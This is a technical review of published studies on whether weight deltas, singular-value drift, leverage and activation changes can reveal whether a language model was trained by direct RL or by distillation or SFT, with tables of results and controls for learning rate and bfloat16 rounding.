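| Training | Relative update norm | Update sparsity | Stable rank | Changes on principal coordinates | Changes on near-zero weights | Singular-value drift |
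|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL (JustRL) | 0.497% | 34.7% | 12.4 | 8.4% | 14.4% | 0.204% |
| SFT on JustRL's answers | 0.719% | 29.0% | 27.6 | 8.5% | 12.2% | 0.0142% |
| On-policy distillation from JustRL | 0.117% | 69.8% | 7.1 | 5.8% | 22.6% | 0.0036% |

Direct RL changed almost as many weights here as SFT did, and in similar kinds of places. Singular values drifted 14 times as much under RL as under SFT, which reverses the earlier pattern. Yu and colleagues call JustRL's delta atypically large and dense but do not explain why.

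Anyone using DeepScaleR as the reference for RL would probably misclassify JustRL, because JustRL's delta is almost seven times as long as DeepScaleR's and its sparsity of 34.7% is much closer to that of either SFT model. By that standard, the student distilled on-policy from JustRL would look more like an RL model than JustRL does.

Stable rank is the one measure that still separates the methods clearly. The study's three RL deltas have stable ranks between 12 and 17, while its three SFT deltas range from 28 to 83. But stable rank also depends on when training stops. In the SFT run on JustRL's answers, it rose from 14.9 at step 400 to 27.6 at step 2,800. Stopping at step 400 would have produced a distilled model with a lower stable rank than DeepScaleR. In an on-policy distillation run from the same teacher, stable rank stayed between 6.2 and 6.8 at all five checkpoints, although the number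 of changed weights kept growing.

### Other public checkpoints

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) drew attention to the idea that RL changes few weights. It reported that 86.0% of the weights in DeepSeek-R1-Zero were the same as in DeepSeek-V3-Base, even after thousands of training steps. In three other models that learned from their own outputs, between 68.5% and 80.8% of the weights were unchanged. In three SFT stages from other model families, only 6% to 15% were unchanged.

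These comparisons are somewhat indirect. The study has no SFT model trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base to compare with R1-Zero. In the three families where the researchers measured both stages, the later stage started from the SFT model, after SFT had already turned the base model into an assistant. Two of the later stages also used DPO, which Mukherjee and colleagues count as RL even though it trains on fixed pairs of answers.

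Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that sparsity comes mainly from training on text the model already finds likely, whether the method is SFT or RL. SFT of a Qwen maths model on its own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, more than R1-Zero's RL did. A method that repeatedly generates new answers and trains on the correct ones left 69.4% unchanged. DPO on text unlike the model's own left only 7% or 8% unchanged. These figures come partly from public models, so the runs differ in more than the source of the text. Still, the conclusion fits the DeepScaleR comparison, and it means SFT on a model's own answers could be mistaken for RL.

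In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured more pairs, including two models that another group had trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, one with SFT and the other with RL. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and RL left 68.3%. Both models were trained on maths and performed about equally well on it, so the gap can't simply be due to one model learning more. SFT also rotated the source's strongest directions and changed its singular values more than RL did. The gap in unchanged weights was wider among models trained from Qwen3-8B-Base, at 0.6% for SFT and about 80% for RL, but the SFT model there was also trained on code, while the two RL models were trained only on maths.

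*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists pairs that fit the pattern less neatly. SFT left 60.4% of the weights unchanged in one model trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 12.1% in another. Among RL models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figure ranged from 46.5% to 85.7%. It was 76.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero, which was trained from the same checkpoint as R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The SFT and RL ranges overlap, so no single cutoff would sort all of these models correctly.

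The main comparisons differ in how much the two models have in common:

| Comparison | Weights unchanged | Same source checkpoint? | Same problems? | Similar accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation from DeepScaleR, SFT on its answers | 83.0%, 26.6% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepScaleR's RL, SFT on its answers | 77.9%, 26.6% | Yes | No | Unclear |
| JustRL's RL, SFT on its answers | 34.7%, 29.0% | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
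| RL and SFT from Qwen3-14B-Base | 68.3%, 18.8% | Yes | Both maths | Yes, on maths |
| RL and SFT from Qwen3-8B-Base | About 80%, 0.6% | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Later stages and SFT stages in Mukherjee and colleagues | 77% to 95%, 6% to 15% | No | Unclear | Unclear |

Only one row has a "yes" in every column, and it does not involve direct RL. For direct RL, the Qwen3-14B pair is the strongest evidence of a real difference, because its two models share a source and perform similarly on maths.

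Different papers can also report different figures for the same two checkpoints. Zhu and colleagues report that DeepScaleR left 53.8% of its weights unchanged, while Wu and colleagues report 77.4%. Zhu and colleagues count a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.1% of its size, which for bfloat16 numbers is the same as exact equality. Yu and colleagues require exact equality and also get 77.4%, so the definitions don't explain the difference. DeepScaleR's weights are available in a 32-bit format, so Zhu and colleagues may have compared them without first rounding them to bfloat16. The difference of 24 percentage points is almost half the gap between RL and SFT in the DeepScaleR comparison, so an inspector would need to measure every reference model the same way as the model under inspection.

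### Where the changes land

RL runs that start from the same checkpoint tend to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, an average of 55% to 60% of the weights changed by at least one of two runs were changed by both, depending on the type of matrix, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

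The proposed explanation has three steps. Each RL update changes the model's behavior only a little. The structure of the pre-trained weights then steers these small updates away from the principal coordinates, where a change would disturb the model most. Finally, bfloat16 hides the smallest changes, which makes the delta look sparser than it is.

To test the middle step, they rotated or reordered parts of the matrices in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's outputs, then ran RL again. In the altered layers, the overlap with the positions that ordinary RL had changed fell to chance, while in the other layers it stayed high. The positions therefore depend heavily on the source checkpoint. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report how much the positions changed by RL overlap with those changed by SFT from the same checkpoint, which would be useful to know.

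Like direct RL, on-policy distillation avoids the principal coordinates, and Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained with DPO and with SimPO, a related method. When they allowed RL to change only the half of the weights that ranked highest as principal coordinates, the model averaged 53.8% on four maths benchmarks, against 57.4% with no restriction. A developer who wanted to hide this sign of RL could therefore force the changes onto the principal coordinates and lose a few points of accuracy.

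Two RL runs change many of the same weights, but in different directions. Wu and colleagues found that the weight changes in DeepScaleR and another RL model from the same source were nearly orthogonal in every layer. An inspector therefore can't detect RL by checking whether a suspect model's weights moved in the same direction as those of one known RL model.

### Singular-value drift and the size of the update

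A longer delta usually changes the singular values more, so the raw drift partly repeats what the relative update norm already measures. *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the change in singular values by the length of the delta. The paper follows DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B through its original distillation and then through more than 3,000 steps of RL by another group. The ratio was about 32% for distillation and 2% for RL.

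The low figure for RL is close to what a random change to the weights would produce, so it isn't evidence that RL specifically preserves the singular values. A square matrix with 1,500 rows has 2.25 million weights but only 1,500 singular values. When such a matrix changes slightly in a random direction, about 1/1,500 of the change's squared length goes into changing the singular values, which is 2.6% of its length. *ISO* reports a more careful version of this calculation, in which a random change scores 1. The RL stage scored between 1.02 and 1.35, depending on the type of matrix, while the distillation stage scored far higher, between 89 and 1,364.

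This ratio does not seem to be a good test for distillation, even though it does not depend directly on the size of the delta. The two stages started from different checkpoints, and the matched comparisons do not show the same contrast. Dividing the drift by the relative update norm in the tables from Yu and colleagues gives only a rough version of the ratio, because the drift is a median over matrices and the norm covers the whole model.

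| Training | Drift divided by relative update norm |
|---|---|
| Original R1 distillation | 25% |
| RL (DeepScaleR) | 2.8% |
| SFT on DeepScaleR's answers | 2.2% |
| RL (JustRL) | 41% |
| SFT on JustRL's answers | 2.0% |

The original distillation again has a high ratio, close to the figure in *ISO*. But SFT on DeepScaleR's answers has a slightly lower ratio than DeepScaleR's own RL, so its greater drift in the earlier table came entirely from its longer delta. JustRL has the highest ratio, even though it was trained by direct RL. The ratio therefore does not reliably distinguish distillation from direct RL.

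## Whether the weights record the method or the training settings

RL runs differ from SFT runs in method, since they have a reward and train on the model's own text, but they also tend to take smaller steps. Researchers then compare the weights in bfloat16, which rounds small changes away. Any of these could explain why RL's weight deltas are shorter and sparser than SFT's, and each explanation leads to a different prediction.

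| Proposed cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The reward | RL changes the weights differently from on-policy distillation, which uses the model's own text without a reward |
| On-policy text | Training on the model's own text gives a small, sparse delta even at a high learning rate |
| Small steps and rounding | Any method gives a sparse delta if the learning rate is low enough, whoever wrote the text |

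The reward explanation looks weak because on-policy distillation from DeepScaleR produced a delta much like DeepScaleR's own. Telling the other two explanations apart requires looking at how training changes a single weight.

### How bfloat16 rounds away small changes

A bfloat16 number uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The exponent selects a range between two neighboring powers of two, and the fraction divides that range into 128 equal steps. A change survives rounding only if it moves the weight more than halfway to the next available number. This threshold is between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's size, depending on where the weight sits in its range.

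Take a weight of 0.01953125:

1. It lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.000122 apart.
2. The next number up is 0.019653 and the next one down is 0.019409.
3. The halfway points are 0.000061 away, or 1/320 of the weight's size.
4. Any smaller change rounds back to 0.01953125.

The size of each change depends mainly on the learning rate. Most of these training runs use the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. A typical step is therefore about as large as the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. Trainers usually add these steps to a 32-bit copy of the weights, called the master weights, so small changes can build up.

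| | Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Typical change per step | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Steps before the bfloat16 value changes, all in one direction | 62 | 7 |
| Rough number of steps if the direction is random | 3,700 | 37 |
| Same weight with no 32-bit copy | Never changes | Never changes |

The random case takes far longer because the typical distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Without a 32-bit copy, the weight rounds back to its old value after every step, so the changes never accumulate.

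Rounding also affects which weights appear to change. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, one typical step is enough to change any weight smaller than about 0.00026, while the weight in the example needs at least 62 steps. This probably helps explain why so many of DeepScaleR's changes fell on near-zero weights.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports measurements from five models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, trained with GRPO on maths problems for 400 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. About 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next, even though about 99% of the gradients were nonzero. The sizes of the weights and steps were enough to predict that at least 95% to 98% of the weights would stay the same.

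The share of weights that change in an RL step depends heavily on the number format. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked a Qwen model with 30 billion weights through five kinds of RL, including agentic RL. Per step, 99.3% to 99.4% of its bfloat16 weights were unchanged, while more than 99.4% of the 32-bit master weights changed. For the GRPO run, the unchanged share was 97.6% in another 16-bit format with more finely spaced values and 99.9% in an 8-bit format.

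These figures are for single steps, and small changes in the master weights can eventually show up in the finished checkpoint. But rounding also affects the total over a whole run. When *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) repeated its training in 32-bit numbers, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed identically.

SFT updates can be just as sparse. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with either SFT or DPO for 600 steps, storing the weights only in bfloat16.

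| Learning rate | Weights unchanged after SFT | Weights unchanged after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 99% | 99% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 90% | 91% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 36% | 37% |

In these runs, the number of weights that changed depended almost entirely on the learning rate and hardly at all on the method. At the two lower rates, plain SFT left more weights unchanged than the 86.0% that Mukherjee and colleagues reported for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. With 32-bit master weights, every weight changed in all of these runs, although some of those changes would disappear if the developer released the model in bfloat16.

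In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) found that 77% to 98% of the weights never changed in a first round of fine-tuning runs because the trainer had stored them in bfloat16. Altaf discarded the results and repeated the training with 32-bit weights. An inspector who sees only a finished SFT checkpoint with this problem could easily mistake it for an RL model.

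### Learning rates in the published comparisons

In the DeepScaleR comparison, SFT had ten times the learning rate of on-policy distillation, and the public checkpoints that Mukherjee and colleagues compared have a similar problem. Piskorz and colleagues looked up their learning rates and found a median of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the three SFT models. For the nine RL and preference-trained models with a known rate, the median was 5 × 10⁻⁷, ten times lower. The gap also appears within each model family that has both stages:

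| Model family | SFT learning rate | Later stage | Later learning rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 |
| Eurus-2, 7B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | PRIME, a form of direct RL | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 40 |

The dense SFT runs also used higher learning rates than the sparse RL runs, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the training method and how much from the learning rate.

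Piskorz and colleagues directly tested the effect of the learning rate. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights to match the next-token probabilities of an 8-billion-weight teacher on medical, science and arithmetic questions. Either the student or the teacher wrote the text, depending on the run. Each run lasted 150 steps, and they repeated every setting with three random seeds.

At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, between 85.3% and 89.6% of the weights changed by less than 0.000001. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the range was 51.9% to 60.0%. In every matched comparison, training on the teacher's text gave a delta at least as sparse as training on the student's own text. This is the opposite of what the on-policy explanation predicts, although the differences were small. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's.

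The effect of the learning rate persisted in a longer experiment, in which Piskorz and colleagues trained a Qwen model on maths for 1,000 steps. At the lower rate, 92% to 93% of the weights stayed within the threshold, compared with 63% to 70% at the higher rate. The teacher-written answers averaged 622 tokens, which is still much shorter than the traces in DeepSeek's distillation data, and the largest student had only 1.5 billion weights.

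The student never learns from a reward in this experiment, so the experiment doesn't directly compare RL with distillation. It does show that training on the model's own text is not enough to make a delta sparse, and that training on a teacher's text doesn't necessarily make it dense.

The learning rate is partly tied to the method, however. Miahi and Belilovsky found that GRPO became unstable in their setup at rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. If developers generally have to run RL at low rates, a sparse delta is still some evidence of RL, even though the rate causes the sparsity. But the limit varies, since Shenfeld and colleagues ran RL at rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, and a developer can also run SFT at a low rate.

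### Leverage and the distance moved

Sparsity and length describe how much the weights changed, but the same amount of change can have very different effects on what a model writes. Shiromani's leverage measure compares the effect of a weight delta with that of a random change of the same length.

The calculation starts with the source checkpoint and a fixed set of texts. If the weights move a small fraction α of the way along the delta Δ, the next-token probabilities at position *t* change by a KL divergence of about:

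$$\text{KL}_t \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \text{Var}_{p_t}(J_t \Delta)$$

Here $J_t \Delta$ is how fast the model's raw score for each possible token changes along the delta, and $p_t$ is the source model's probability for each token. The formula uses the variance because raising every score equally leaves the probabilities the same. Averaging over all positions and dividing by the square of the relative update norm *r* gives the effect per unit of squared distance, and leverage ρ is the ratio of that effect to its average for random directions:

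$$c(\Delta) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{1}{2}\text{Var}_{p_t}(J_t \Delta)\right]}{r^2}, \qquad \rho = \frac{c(\Delta)}{c(\text{random})}$$

Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and only one of them affects its output. On average, a random delta has 1/1,000 of its squared length on that weight. A delta that changes only that weight therefore has a leverage of 1,000, while a typical random delta has a leverage of about 1.

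Shiromani measured leverage in several model families whose developers had released checkpoints from different stages of training. The two SFT stages, both from the Olmo 3 family, scored 5.4 and 5.7. The RL stages in models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 388 and 1,508. Five of those RL runs started from the same Olmo 3 base model that Shiromani used as the reference for SFT, so the choice of source checkpoint can't explain the gap.

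But the SFT stages had also moved the weights more than 100 times as far. To see whether distance mattered, Shiromani ran SFT on Qwen2.5-7B and measured leverage during training.

| Training | Relative update norm | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| SFT of Qwen2.5-7B | 0.05% | 804 |
| SFT of Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 235 |
| SFT of Qwen2.5-7B, higher learning rate | 0.3% | 79 |
| Released Olmo 3 SFT | 15% to 16% | 5.4 to 5.7 |
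| Released RL, 7B and 8B models | 0.06% to 0.15% | 388 to 1,508 |

An SFT model whose weights have moved only a little has leverage in the same range as a released RL model. At matched distances, the released RL deltas had 1.2 to 4.5 times the leverage of the Qwen2.5-7B SFT runs. Without matching, they had roughly 70 to 280 times the leverage, so most of the gap came from how far the weights had moved.

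The remaining gap is hard to attribute to RL because the SFT runs used general chat data, one random seed per learning rate, and a different base model from the released RL stages. Other choices in the training recipe can have at least as large an effect. Starting from the same OLMo 2 checkpoint, Shiromani ran DPO twice with the developer's recipe and three times with a plain one. At the same distance, the developer's recipe gave 4.7 to 6.4 times as much leverage, mainly because of its loss function and larger batches.

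A more promising difference is that GRPO's leverage did not fall steadily with distance. Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on school maths problems at three learning rates, and leverage stayed between 200 and 320. With SFT of the same model, leverage fell from 267 at a relative update norm of 0.024% to about 32 by 0.2%, while GRPO's was still 232 at 0.23%. Leverage was also fairly steady in the released RL stage of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, at 480 to 620 across 13 checkpoints.

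Distance alone can't explain this difference, and neither can rounding during training, because all the 0.5B runs used 32-bit master weights. But the GRPO runs lasted only 150 steps, and they used maths problems while SFT used chat data. DPO with one loss also showed flat or rising leverage when Shiromani combined it with an otherwise plain recipe. A test based on this pattern would need several checkpoints from the same run, because a single checkpoint doesn't show how leverage changed.

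### Why rank needs a noise baseline

In the comparisons by Yu and colleagues, stable rank separated the three RL deltas from the three SFT deltas, even when sparsity did not. To interpret such a number, an inspector needs to know what the same measure gives for random noise. Altaf uses the following approximation for the stable rank of a random matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns:

$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n})^2}$$

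A random square matrix has a stable rank of about a quarter of its number of rows, or about 384 for a matrix with 1,536 rows. DeepScaleR's delta had a median stable rank of 16.1, and SFT on its answers gave 46.5. Both are far more concentrated than noise, so the larger figure does not mean that SFT made a nearly random change.

Other measures of rank can suggest the opposite. Altaf counted the singular values that were at least 1% as large as the biggest one. An SFT delta for Qwen2.5-0.5B had 97% of the maximum possible count, close to the 99.6% for noise, but its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The count mostly reflects the delta's long tail of weak directions, while stable rank mostly reflects its few strong ones.

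Altaf also varied the training data and method. The runs in the first three rows below used the same number of training tokens. The DPO runs started from the SFT model. The values are shares of the largest possible rank.

| Training of Qwen2.5-0.5B | Stable rank |
|---|---|
| SFT on instructions | 0.097 |
| Next-token training on Wikipedia | 0.093 |
| Next-token training on Wikipedia with the words shuffled | 0.042 |
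| DPO | 0.053 |
| DPO with half the preferences swapped at random | 0.055 |
| Random noise | 0.436 |

Supervised training on shuffled words gave the lowest stable rank, so a low value is not specific to RL or preference training. The contrast in the DeepScaleR comparison could partly reflect the training text. Random seeds are less of a concern, since second runs with new seeds and data samples changed the average by no more than about 0.001.

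Stable rank can't confirm that two checkpoints are related. Altaf compared a released OLMo 2 SFT model with the main released version of its supposed base model and found a cosine similarity of 0.00 between their weights. The difference between these apparently unrelated models had a stable rank of 0.077, almost the same as the 0.080 for the real SFT delta. An inspector should check the cosine similarity before treating the difference between two checkpoints as the result of training. For ordinary post-training in Altaf's set of models, the cosine similarity was at least 0.99.

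### The case for on-policy text

The best evidence that on-policy text matters comes from research on forgetting, where a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Shenfeld and colleagues trained many copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RL or SFT on maths, science questions and tool use. RL improved the model on each new task with little effect on its other abilities, while SFT tended to damage those abilities.

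Learning rates are less obviously a problem here because their ranges overlapped, going up to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for RL and 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT. The maths answers used for SFT came from DeepSeek-R1, so the maths part of the experiment compared direct RL with trace distillation.

RL and SFT differ both in who writes the answers and in whether training pushes down wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these factors on the science questions:

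| Method | Model writes the answers? | Pushes down wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Yes | No | Similar to GRPO |
| SimPO | No | Yes | Similar to SFT |
| SFT | No | No | Higher |

Reinforce with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones amounts to repeated supervised fine-tuning on correct answers newly sampled from the model itself, so the source of the text mattered more than the penalty for wrong answers.

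The proposed explanation is that a model stays close to its original behavior when it learns from its own correct answers. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and both B and C are correct. Dropping A and rescaling the others gives 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one is log(1/0.4) = 0.92, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. A teacher that always writes C would pull the model toward a distribution with a divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, RL with a 0/1 reward finds the successful model closest to its starting point, a principle they call RL's Razor.

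SFT can have the same advantage if its training text is close enough to what the model would already write. In a small image-classification experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels that would change the model's behavior least. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. They also found that a model trained by SFT on data from an RL-trained model matched RL's balance between new and old abilities.

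*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. RL caused less forgetting than SFT on answers from a larger Llama model. It also caused less forgetting than SFT on correct answers that the original model had written in advance, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced the forgetting from SFT. SFT on traces produced by RL similarly reduced forgetting, which suggests that a student can acquire this sign of RL through text alone.

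Chen and colleagues also lowered the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁵. This reduced forgetting in SFT on the model's own answers, but the model learned the new task less well, even with more passes through the data. In their setup, lowering the rate did not give SFT both of RL's benefits, learning the new task well and forgetting little.

In experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, by contrast, students trained with a low learning rate and forward KL learned the new tasks and forgot little, whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. With reverse KL at the same rate, average forgetting was still small, but students often failed to learn from the teacher's text. On the medical questions, they reached 5.7% accuracy with the teacher's text and 69.3% with their own. The source of the text had little effect on forgetting, possibly because both versions had the same target, the teacher's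 next-token probabilities. In the other two papers, changing from RL to SFT also changed which answers the model learned to give. Forgetting may depend mainly on how far those answers are from the model's existing behavior, with on-policy text being one way to keep them close.

Even so, the amount a model forgets doesn't reliably show how much its weights changed, because behavior can shift only slightly after a large weight change or considerably after a small one. In the image experiment, no measure of weight change predicted forgetting well. The best had an R² of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task.

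### What survives the controls

The sparsity of a weight delta reflects the learning rate, the number format and the distance moved more than the training method. On-policy text seems to help a model keep its old abilities, but SFT on an RL-trained model's text can have the same effect. An inspector could therefore treat low forgetting as a sign that the training text was close to the model's own, but could not tell from it whether the model itself went through RL.

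There is little evidence that the reward itself has a distinctive effect on the weights. Altaf's DPO runs had almost the same stable rank with real preferences as with half of them swapped at random, even though labels swapped this way carry no information about preferences. The directions of the deltas did differ, but an inspector would need suitable reference runs from the same source checkpoint to compare them. High leverage isn't specific to training with a reward either, because the released DPO stages scored from 378 to 22,570, often higher than RL.

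The best remaining candidate for telling direct RL from distillation is that GRPO keeps its leverage as the weights move further from the source checkpoint. To test this, researchers would need to train copies of one checkpoint on the same problems with direct RL, on-policy distillation and SFT, using the same learning rate and number format, and compare the models at equal distances from the source. If on-policy distillation also kept its leverage, the pattern would be another sign of on-policy text. If only direct RL did, the pattern would be a reason to suspect that a model had learned from a reward.

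## Differences in activations and reasoning mechanisms

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. Unlike weights, they change with the text the model is reading or writing. At each token, every layer receives a list of several thousand activations, adds its own results and passes the list on. An inspector can give the same text to a finished checkpoint and its source checkpoint and compare their activations.

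Comparing activations could reveal more than counting changed weights, which gives little idea of what the changes do. Researchers can sometimes link a pattern of activations to a kind of reasoning, such as checking an earlier step.

### How far the activations move

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity between a trained model's activations and its base model's. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports it for four Qwen and Llama base models. Each is compared with DeepSeek's distilled version and with a SimpleRL-Zoo version, which another group trained from the same base by RL alone. The RL models' activations had an average cosine of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, an angle of about 1°. For the distilled models, the cosine was 0.79 to 0.96, or 38° to 16°.

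The contrast is large, but it comes from a preliminary run, and Tsatsos warns that the RL models in it had barely changed from their base models and so can't support conclusions about RL in general. Tsatsos left them out of the main study for this reason. The comparisons of weights have the same problem, because how far a model had moved explained much of the apparent effect of the training method.

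The main study also shows that large shifts aren't specific to distillation. For each model, Tsatsos calculated the direction from its average activation on safe prompts to its average on unsafe ones. Distillation rotated this direction by 31° to 35° and ordinary instruction tuning by 17° to 34°. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, whose training included RL from human feedback, the rotation was 24°. An inspector who found a large rotation could conclude that a model had changed a lot since its source checkpoint, but not which kind of training had changed it.

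### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called constructive model diffing to test how much of a reasoning model's advantage a base model can gain from a few well-timed changes to its activations. The paper applies the method to nine reasoning models. Four are Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which another group trained by RL directly from Qwen base models, and four are R1-Distill models. The ninth is Qwen's QwQ-32B, which went through SFT on reasoning demonstrations and then RL.

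The method starts by sorting a reasoning model's sentences into categories. The researchers collected about 430,000 sentences from reasoning traces and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each sentence with a few features and tries to rebuild the activations from them:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{enc}})), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

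Here *x* is the sentence's average activation and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version. TopK keeps the three strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Most autoencoders for language models have thousands of features, but these had only 5 to 15, so each feature had to capture a broad kind of sentence. A language model then gave the features names such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Performing Calculations", based on example sentences.

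The next stage fits a steering vector for each category. A steering vector is a list of numbers that pushes a model toward some behavior when added to its activations.

1. The reasoning model answers about 9,800 training questions.
2. The base model reads the answers and predicts each next token. The researchers keep the positions where its top prediction differs from what the reasoning model wrote.
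3. The autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activations at each of these positions and assigns a category.
4. Training adjusts that category's vector to make the reasoning model's token more likely when the vector is added to the base model's activations. A small extra network learns how strongly to apply it.

Steering replaces the base model's activation $h$ with $h + \alpha(h, c)\, v_c$, where $c$ is the category, $v_c$ is the category's vector, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The base model's weights never change.

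On a new problem, both models predict the next token from the text so far. If they agree, the hybrid outputs that token. If they disagree, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's activations, and the base model chooses the token with the matching vector added to its activations. The reasoning model therefore influences when and in which direction the base model is steered, but the base model generates the text.

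The score is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

On MATH-500, for example, the Qwen2.5-32B base model scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B 95.8%. The hybrid closed 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap between the base and reasoning models, or about 60%. With R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as the reasoning model, it closed 5.4 of 36.5 points, or 15%.

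| Reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% | 95.2% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 80.8% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 62.2% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | 67.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% | −1.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% | −2.6% |
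| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 18.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 19.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 19.9% |

A negative figure means steering made the base model worse, and a figure above 100% means the hybrid outscored the reasoning model. Recovery averaged 76% for the four RL models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the distilled models, which matches the average over GSM8K and MATH-500. Including the third set of problems lowers the average to 8.5%.

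### What the recovery gap could mean

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning its base model already has. They think distillation adds new kinds of reasoning or substantially changes existing ones, because the teacher may reason in ways the student's base model cannot.

Control experiments on two of the RL models support the part of the claim about RL. With the full method, recovery on GSM8K and MATH-500 averaged about 77%. Steering toward a randomly chosen category reduced it to 20–28%, and random vectors of the same length made the hybrid perform worse than the base model. The gains therefore depended on both the vectors and the choice of category.

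The conclusion about distillation is less secure because the RL models all come from one project and the distilled models all come from another, with different developers and training data. Eight of the nine pairs also use a Qwen2.5 base. Recovery varied with model size too. Among the distilled models, it was close to zero for the two smaller ones and almost 20% for the two larger ones, while among the RL models it was highest for the smallest. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models already have more of the teacher's kinds of reasoning. Whatever the reason, an inspector would need reference models of a similar size.

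They also argue that models of similar size perform similarly, so differences in ability can't explain the gap. Performance is similar at 32 billion parameters but not at 1.5 billion, where the RL model scored 58.6% on MATH-500 and the distilled model 93.4%. The best comparison is therefore between the three 32B models, which share a base model and score between 95.8% and 98.3% on MATH-500. Among these, recovery was 67.5% for the RL model, 19.7% for the distilled model and 19.9% for QwQ-32B.

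Even so, Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well on distilled models. The vectors are trained to reproduce the reasoning model's tokens, whether or not those tokens help solve the problem. If a student has picked up its teacher's phrasing, the vectors may mostly capture that phrasing. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH-500, 82% of the steered positions were categorized as "Problem Restatement" and another 17% as "Metacognitive Markers". Steering a base model to restate the problem probably does little for its accuracy. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, the most common category was "Performing Calculations".

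High recovery would be useful evidence that an unknown model had not learned mainly from a teacher's traces, the way DeepSeek's students did. It would be weaker evidence of direct RL, because on-policy distillation and SFT on a model's own correct answers might also produce high recovery, and none of the nine models was trained with either method.

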